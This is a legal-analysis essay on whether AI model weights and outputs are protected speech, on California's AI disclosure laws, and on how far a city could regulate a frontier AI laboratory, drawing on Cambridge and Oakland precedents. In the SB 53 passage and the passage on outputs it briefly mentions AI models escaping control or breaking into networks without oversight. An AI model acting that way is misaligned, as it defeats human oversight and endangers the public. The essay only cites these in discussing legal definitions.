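Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks that weights fall outside these cases. Programmers can read source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot learn what a model's billions of numbers mean by reading them. People distribute weights mainly so that a computer can run the model. He also argues that weights do not count as speech just because having them teaches someone about the model. He borrows an analogy from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who says that padlocks are not speech even though the best way to explain one is to hand it over.

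He concedes two exceptions. First, a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He adds that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does need them. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, though a restriction could still survive intermediate scrutiny.

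Rozenshtein was answering a comment to the Commerce Department led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla. Its signatories warned that export controls on published weights might be unconstitutional and obstruct scientific dialogue. One could develop that position by treating weights as scientific data. Like weights, the raw output of a seismograph is unreadable to almost everyone, but a ban on publishing it would look like censorship of science. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a machine act. That is true of most users, but some researchers study weights to find out what a model has learned, and they have a better claim than a company that only wants to run the model.

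Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, goes further in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a language model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data encoding a body of human speech that the developer selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis sees no reason why encoding the compilation as weights should remove its First Amendment protection. He compares weights to a compact disc, which is also unreadable without a machine, and adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

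The Fox News example is convincing for a law aimed at the views in a model's training data. It is harder to accept Paradis's view that strict scrutiny should also apply to laws on a model's size or release, which Paradis compares to a limit on the resolution of images. A model produces text that nobody wrote, unlike a disc, which plays back the song a musician recorded. And a rule requiring a laboratory to guard its weights against theft applies whatever the training data contained. Paradis also concedes that laws can sometimes survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake.

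Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with each other, but not weights. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher still think courts would probably uphold a requirement to get a license before releasing a model, even if models were speech, because a licensing scheme can include procedural safeguards.

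The Supreme Court described those safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. If models are speech, a state law that let an agency delay a release for a year without going to court would probably be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think orders to keep AI research secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

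### Are model outputs speech?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that chatbot outputs are not protected speech because no person communicates through them. He developed the point with Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein in a 2024 Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, for example, though OpenAI's engineers almost certainly don't know. Developers design such models to produce nearly any text, including opinions that both the developer and the user reject. The three scholars therefore treat a model as a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than speech itself. They accept that a state could not ban outputs that criticize the government.

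Few scholars who argue that the First Amendment protects AI output claim that the chatbot itself has rights. Cass Sunstein of Harvard focuses on the rights of people who speak through an AI system or read what it produces. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely on the rights of users and of the companies that shape a model's answers. According to Mark and Scher, Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected the speech of foreign propagandists for the benefit of American readers.

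In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) builds much of the argument on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that Corliss Lamont send in a postcard before the post office would deliver a Chinese communist magazine to him. Barthold then responds to the objection that readers might have a right only to whatever is left after the state has regulated the source. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold argues that an AI company facing penalties would likewise restrict its model's answers.

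Still, people wrote the magazine and the books. Mark and Scher object that a falling tree does not become a speaker just because someone hears it. But they expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, as an amplified form of that person's own speech. This seems the strongest argument for protection. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a petition is speaking, and a state that made the chatbot refuse would burden a human speaker. The argument is much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a computer network, because there is no reader or message.

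Barthold also argues that developers have their own speech rights. He considers a company's choices about training data, objectives and guardrails as editorial as a newspaper's. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, doubted that this holds once people hand the decisions to an AI system. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech will also find it harder to disown them in a defamation suit.

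Courts have said little so far. The best-known ruling came in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking with a bot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." Barthold calls this wrong in law and logic. But the judge declined to treat the outputs as speech only at that early stage, and she let the company invoke its users' rights. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

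A Minnesota case has not settled the question either. xAI challenged a state law that bans AI tools that generate realistic nude images of clothed people and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge denied a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

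### How a safety rule could survive

A state may be able to restrict dangerous models even if some speech is at stake. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have tested this. The bill would have required frontier developers to certify that they had reasonably excluded hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. Developers that could not certify this would have had to take precautions against such use, which would have ruled out releasing some models' weights.

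Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, writing before the veto, thought the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny. They argued that preventing mass deaths is plainly a substantial interest, since the Supreme Court has accepted even access to broadcast television as one. They also thought the bill targeted what models enable, not the ideas in them, and fit its purpose because it restricted a release only when the developer could not certify that the model was reasonably safe. In their view, the bill would pass even if it kept some models from ever being released, just as a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though the ban stops protesters from burning effigies.

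They accepted that California could lose if it administered the law badly, for instance by rejecting certifications without reading them or setting standards that officials knew nobody could meet.

The analysis is weakest in claiming that such a rule has nothing to do with expression, because a state that requires a model to refuse weapons instructions is objecting to what the text communicates. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court demanded more than intermediate scrutiny when a ban on aiding terrorist groups covered legal training and advice, but the government still won because of the danger to national security. A rule against helping people build biological weapons would have a good chance under the same approach. A state's case weakens as the harm becomes less grave or less certain. Barthold expects bans on AI companions for minors, and broad bans on AI giving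 expert advice, to fail strict scrutiny.

### When a state may compel disclosure

Until recently, courts usually applied *Zauderer* to laws that required businesses to disclose facts, and the state usually won. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace the change to *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centers to post notices about services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial subject.

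In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked two more California laws. One made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar categories the state had chosen. The other made online businesses assess the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content. In both cases the court found that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It objected that companies had to give opinions on contested subjects, though it suggested a state could require a platform to publish its existing moderation policies.

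AB 2013, California's law on training data, asks for something drier. Developers must cover twelve topics in a high-level summary, including the sources of their datasets, the number of data points and whether they used synthetic data. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled its speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning on speech:

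1. A duty to publish information faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.
2. These summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data.
3. xAI said that California really wanted to root out bias and influence Grok's answers. But the language it cited came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute regulates outputs.
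4. Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. He still chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.
5. The state probably has a substantial interest, since it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use the information. Whether the law demands more than it needs would depend on evidence not yet before the court.

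xAI therefore had not shown that it was likely to win. But Bernal added that it had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, since evidence might later prove the summaries useless to consumers or broader than necessary. This makes the ruling a fragile victory for California. Under *Zauderer* the state would hardly have had to worry about either point.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision as of November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California defends the summaries as factual product information subject to a more lenient test. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, which often litigates against government censorship, filed a brief supporting relaxed review (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). At the hearing,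 Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the statute's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive.

### The climate ruling and SB 53

Nine days before that hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on two California climate laws. The case did not involve AI, but a published panel opinion normally binds later panels of the same court. The judges distinguished the laws by the kind of statement each required.

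The Ninth Circuit allowed California to proceed with requiring companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech that investors can use, and applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) says the majority stressed that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. But the court held that California probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or their own climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to make value judgments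 about how climate change should affect their strategy. The ruling is preliminary, and one judge dissented in part.

AB 2013 looks fairly safe under this division. A developer knows what data it trained on, although it may have to estimate how much personal information a scraped dataset contains. SB 53 is more mixed:

- **Incident reports** are accounts of events, and they go to the state, not the public. They are the hardest part to attack.
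- **Safety frameworks** describe a company's own practices, much like a platform's existing moderation policies. A developer could answer that SB 53 also makes it adopt a framework to describe.
- **Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments** require predictions. A challenger would compare them to the climate-risk reports and to the assessments of harm to children.

California has a decent defense of the risk assessments. The climate law made companies predict politics and public opinion, whereas a frontier developer summarizes its tests of its own product. The harm at issue is mass death or enormous property damage, which people of all political views want to avoid. It is less clear whether the summaries are commercial speech, because many of the potential victims of a catastrophe are neither customers nor investors.

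If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, but the state would find it difficult to prove that its law was narrowly tailored. In the climate case, the judges said California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Applied to AI, that reasoning would lead states to regulate how companies build models rather than require transparency, and such rules are much more exposed to a Commerce Clause challenge.

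Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could also endanger New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The danger to those laws is less immediate because both states are outside the Ninth Circuit, and their federal courts could disagree with it.

Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to tie disclosures to the product and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A state could require a developer to list the tests it ran to see whether its model could help with biological weapons, along with the dates, the scores and any outside reviewers. The developer would not have to say how likely a disaster is, and readers could judge the results for themselves.

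## What the limits mean for a city that wants to restrict an AI laboratory

The constitutional limits on states also bind their cities, but a city's first obstacle is its own state. The state can take back nearly any power it has given the city, and it doesn't need a constitutional reason.

Some cities are trying to regulate AI despite these limits. In November 2026 the council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously to ban the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence (WBIW, *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on November 19 but acknowledged that AI carries risks (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, 2026). San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would find it harder than Bloomington to regulate AI because California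 has already legislated on the subject.

### Home rule and state preemption

Home rule is a general grant of lawmaking power from a state to its cities. It lets a city act without finding a state statute that authorizes each thing it wants to do, but state law usually prevails if the two conflict. California's constitution lets cities make police regulations within their borders that do not conflict with the state's general laws. Cities with their own charters, such as San Francisco, also control municipal affairs like the pay of city employees, but a court would almost certainly treat catastrophic risk from AI as a statewide concern rather than a municipal affair.

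The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) expressly preempts any local law adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns "their management of catastrophic risk." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists local preemption among the changes meant to address opponents' objections.

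The clause covers only developers of models above the computing threshold, so a city may still regulate developers of smaller models. The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Harm by a chatbot to one teenager falls outside this definition, as does noise from a cooling plant. Because the clause uses the word "specifically", it should also leave in place a fire code that applies to every office in the city.

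A city might try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason for its rule. This worked for California in 1983, when the Supreme Court let the state halt new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to store their waste. Federal law reserved nuclear safety to the federal government, but the state's declared concern was cost. San Francisco could likewise say it was banning large training runs to save electricity. A judge might not accept that reason if the council's hearings had been all about human extinction.

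Even a successful free-speech challenge to SB 53 might not let cities make their own rules. The Act is severable, so a court can strike down one part and leave the rest. If a court struck down the reporting duties, the ban on local rules could remain, leaving California with no state or local reporting requirements.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 also limits the state's cities. It permits restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The wording is nearly identical to the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states. According to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*, the Montana law counts infrastructure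 as a computing resource, so it should cover data centers.

Montana applies strict scrutiny, a test from constitutional law, to restrictions on computing, whether or not computing is speech. A company could therefore challenge a Montana city's ban on training without arguing that model weights are speech. The city could probably show a compelling interest in preventing a catastrophe, but it would find it much harder to show that the ban was necessary if the company could do the same training in the next county.

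The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted 12 bills in nine states, as of late April 2026, that would limit local authority over AI. Five were right-to-compute bills, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Three, in Georgia and Florida, concerned local governments' dealings with foreign-run AI. Four of the 12 bills had failed and two were advancing.

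The Center, which campaigns against what it calls abusive preemption, says that an Illinois bill would preempt all local regulation of AI and deny cities their home rule powers. But the language it quotes covers only the processing of personal data, so an Illinois city could still require a laboratory to secure its model weights.

In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Center, compares local AI rules to indoor smoking bans. In her view, a right to compute does not prevent a government from regulating for legitimate reasons, such as protecting children. ALEC would require the government to have a compelling reason and prove that the restriction is necessary. Most local health rules would be hard to defend under that standard, since courts normally uphold them on much weaker evidence.

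### Cambridge and its laboratories

Where state law leaves room, the best-known example of a city regulating research comes from biology. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. That July the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a three-month pause on experiments needing the higher levels of containment. The city later extended the pause while a board of residents studied the risks.

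The board recommended letting the work proceed with precautions, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance required everyone in the city to follow the federal safety guidelines, which otherwise bound only federally funded researchers. Laboratories also had to prepare safety manuals, train their staff and monitor for escaped organisms, and a city biohazards committee oversaw the work. The ordinance banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. Cambridge later added permits for companies, and the city still became a center of the biotechnology industry.

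No court appears to have ruled on Cambridge's ordinance. A Commerce Clause challenge would have been weak, because the rules treated local and outside institutions alike and governed only work done in the city. In *The Scientist's Right to Research*, an article from the late 1970s, the law professor John Robertson argued that the First Amendment protects research because the freedom to publish findings means little if the state can stop people from obtaining them. He accepted that the state may restrict dangerous methods, but argued that it needs an extremely strong reason to stop research because it fears the knowledge. Cambridge's rules would be allowed under this view, because the city feared the microbes rather than the knowledge. The Supreme Court has also never recognized a general right to research.

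Cambridge's next dispute did reach a court. Arthur D. Little, a consulting and research firm, had contracts to test small quantities of chemical warfare agents for the Defense Department. Its laboratory stood within several hundred feet of homes and shops. In March 1984 the city's health commissioner banned the testing, storage, transportation and disposal of five agents. The company sued, and the state's highest court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). The judges rejected each of its objections:

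1. The city had held no hearing and made no formal findings. It did not have to, because this was a general rule, even though only one company was doing what it prohibited. The company had also asked too late for a jury.
2. The Constitution gives national defense to the federal government. But the effect on defense was speculative and indirect, since the Pentagon could do its research elsewhere. The company warned that other cities would copy Cambridge, which the court found too hypothetical.
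3. Federal statutes regulated chemical weapons research. None of them required or encouraged private companies to do it, and together they did not occupy the field.
4. The company could not obey both the ban and its federal contracts. The court replied that a contract is not federal law and cannot override a city's safety rules.
5. The ban was arbitrary, according to the company. It had to show that no conceivable ground supported the rule, and it could not. An advisory committee had called the risk unacceptable, while a consultant thought a release unlikely but not impossible.
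6. The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. A reasonable safety rule may still do so.

Justice Neil Lynch dissented on the fifth point. He thought such deference suits an elected legislature but leaves almost no check on an appointed official. An AI company challenging a health commissioner's order would surely quote him.

The ruling is useful to cities but leaves major legal questions unresolved. Arthur D. Little made no commerce or speech claim, and the commissioner relied on a state statute that let local health officials ban harmful activities. San Francisco could not similarly rely on a general health power, because SB 53 specifically displaces local rules on catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which gives federal contractors some of the protection that the Massachusetts court refused.

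### Oakland's nuclear-free zone

A federal court in California was much less sympathetic to a city five years later. In November 1988, 57 percent of Oakland's voters approved an ordinance that banned nuclear weapons work and reactors in the city and restricted the transport of radioactive materials. It made no exception for the federal government, although the Navy had several bases nearby. The Justice Department sued, and in August 1990 a district judge blocked nearly all of the ordinance.

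Nevins (1990), in *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, explains that the judge relied partly on the federal government's war powers and partly on two federal statutes, one on atomic energy and one on hazardous cargo. The judge conceded that the ordinance would interfere only slightly with defense. But he distinguished it from the Cambridge ban, which he considered a narrow health measure, because Oakland's ordinance expressed disapproval of nuclear weapons and aimed to change national policy. Nevins criticizes the judge for not asking whether some provisions had legitimate local purposes. Oakland did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision, and a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

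In the 1970s New York City required a permit to operate a nuclear reactor within its borders. A federal court struck down the requirement because federal nuclear statutes preempted it, as *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts. A local permit for an AI laboratory looks similar, but Congress has not given any federal agency the kind of control over AI safety that it gave over nuclear safety.

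The council's stated reasons for an ordinance therefore matter. An ordinance that opens by declaring opposition to the race to superintelligence would remind a judge of Oakland, while one that describes specific hazards at specific sites would look more like Cambridge. The Oakland comparison would be strongest for a laboratory doing military work, since most AI development has nothing to do with the war powers.

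### Three ordinances

Suppose San Francisco considers three ordinances. The first requires a safety permit for any site in the city where a company develops frontier models. The second bans training runs in the city that use more than 10^26 operations. The third bars companies based in the city from releasing their model weights anywhere in the world.

| | State preemption | Federal preemption | Commerce Clause | First Amendment |
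|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Site permit** | Fails on catastrophic risk; ordinary fire and building conditions survive | Passes for now | Passes if all companies face the same conditions | Probably passes, depending on what the company must publish |
| **Training ban** | Fails if the aim is to prevent catastrophe | Probably passes for now | Probably passes; the company can train elsewhere | Uncertain |
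| **Ban on releasing weights** | Fails | Probably passes for now | Probably fails for releases outside the city | Uncertain, and the most exposed of the three |

San Francisco would lose under the state-law limits in the first column, so a challenger might never need the others. The other limits matter more in a state that has left its cities free to act.

*Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985) helps cities answer claims of federal preemption. A Florida county required blood-plasma centers to test donors for hepatitis and check their breath for alcohol, on top of federal safety rules. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the county's power to impose these requirements. It treated local ordinances like state laws and presumed that local health rules can coexist with federal ones. For now, there is no federal AI safety statute for the three ordinances to conflict with.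 If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the permit would be the most likely of the three to be preempted, because the bill's auditing provision covers local approval schemes.

A carelessly drafted permit could violate the Commerce Clause. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's rule that milk sold as pasteurized must come from a plant within five miles of the city's central square. The Court did so even though the rule also excluded dairies elsewhere in Wisconsin, because Madison could have inspected distant plants instead. San Francisco's permit would have the same defect if the city accepted safety audits only from firms with an office there.

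The ban on releasing weights is harder to defend because California gives a city power only within its borders, and the ban governs publication everywhere. The company's local headquarters gives the city some connection to the decision to publish, but the Ninth Circuit struck down California's royalty on out-of-state art sales despite a similar connection.

The permit's free-speech risk comes from what the company must write in its application. Berkeley once required phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the ordinance. It considered the warning factual and uncontroversial and applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, even though the warning wasn't correcting a misleading advertisement. Berkeley still lost in 2020, when a district judge held that federal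 regulation of phones preempted the warning. Requiring a list of completed safety tests would resemble Berkeley's notice. If the company had to predict the chance of disaster, it could cite the Ninth Circuit's 2026 climate ruling in its challenge.

Robertson's distinction helps a city that bans training less than it helped Cambridge. If the council fears that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, its concern is the spread of knowledge, which Robertson thought the most suspect reason for restricting research. The city has a stronger case if it fears that a model will break into computer networks by itself. A ban on releasing weights also raises the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. If they are, the ban is a prior restraint.

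Scholars writing on AI answer only some of these questions. Rozenshtein, Paradis, and Mark and Scher discuss model weights and licensing, and Frazier discusses state rules on training, but they focus on state or federal regulation. We have to infer how their arguments apply to a city. We also have to infer how the cases on plasma, milk, phones and weapons apply, since none of them involved AI.

### Where the comparison with a biology laboratory fails

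To test nerve agents in Cambridge, Arthur D. Little had to bring them there. An AI company, however, can keep its researchers in San Francisco and train its models on chips in Texas, so San Francisco's training ban might not prevent any training. A ban that is easy to avoid puts little burden on interstate commerce, which helps the city. But it also provides little benefit, since residents face the same risk from the model wherever the company trains it.

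The city could instead ban directing a large training run from an office in San Francisco, wherever the chips are. That rule would at least regulate work done inside the city. A challenger would argue that its real purpose was to control computing in Texas, and judges who reason as the Eighth Circuit did about Minnesota's drug-price law would probably agree. The company could also move its researchers, though moving them costs more than renting chips elsewhere.

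The second difference is that moving nerve agents to a remote military base protects the people of Cambridge, whereas moving a training run does not protect San Franciscans from a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic. This weakens the city's case for special local authority and supports California's decision to treat the matter as statewide.

The contrast with recombinant DNA is weaker. An escaped microbe could also have spread around the world, but Cambridge regulated the research anyway. Its rules made sense because they reduced the danger in the laboratory, where it began. The closest equivalent for AI is a rule requiring developers to protect model weights from theft at buildings in the city. This part of the site permit has the best parallel in older law, but SB 53 bars San Francisco from imposing it on frontier developers if the city's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

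Data centers are different because their noise and their demands on land, water and electricity are local. By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted them, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Zoning gives these governments a familiar source of authority that doesn't require them to prove anything about superintelligence. The county that hosts the chips may therefore have more power over a training run than the city that hosts the laboratory's offices, unless the county is in a state like Montana, where the company could invoke its right to compute.
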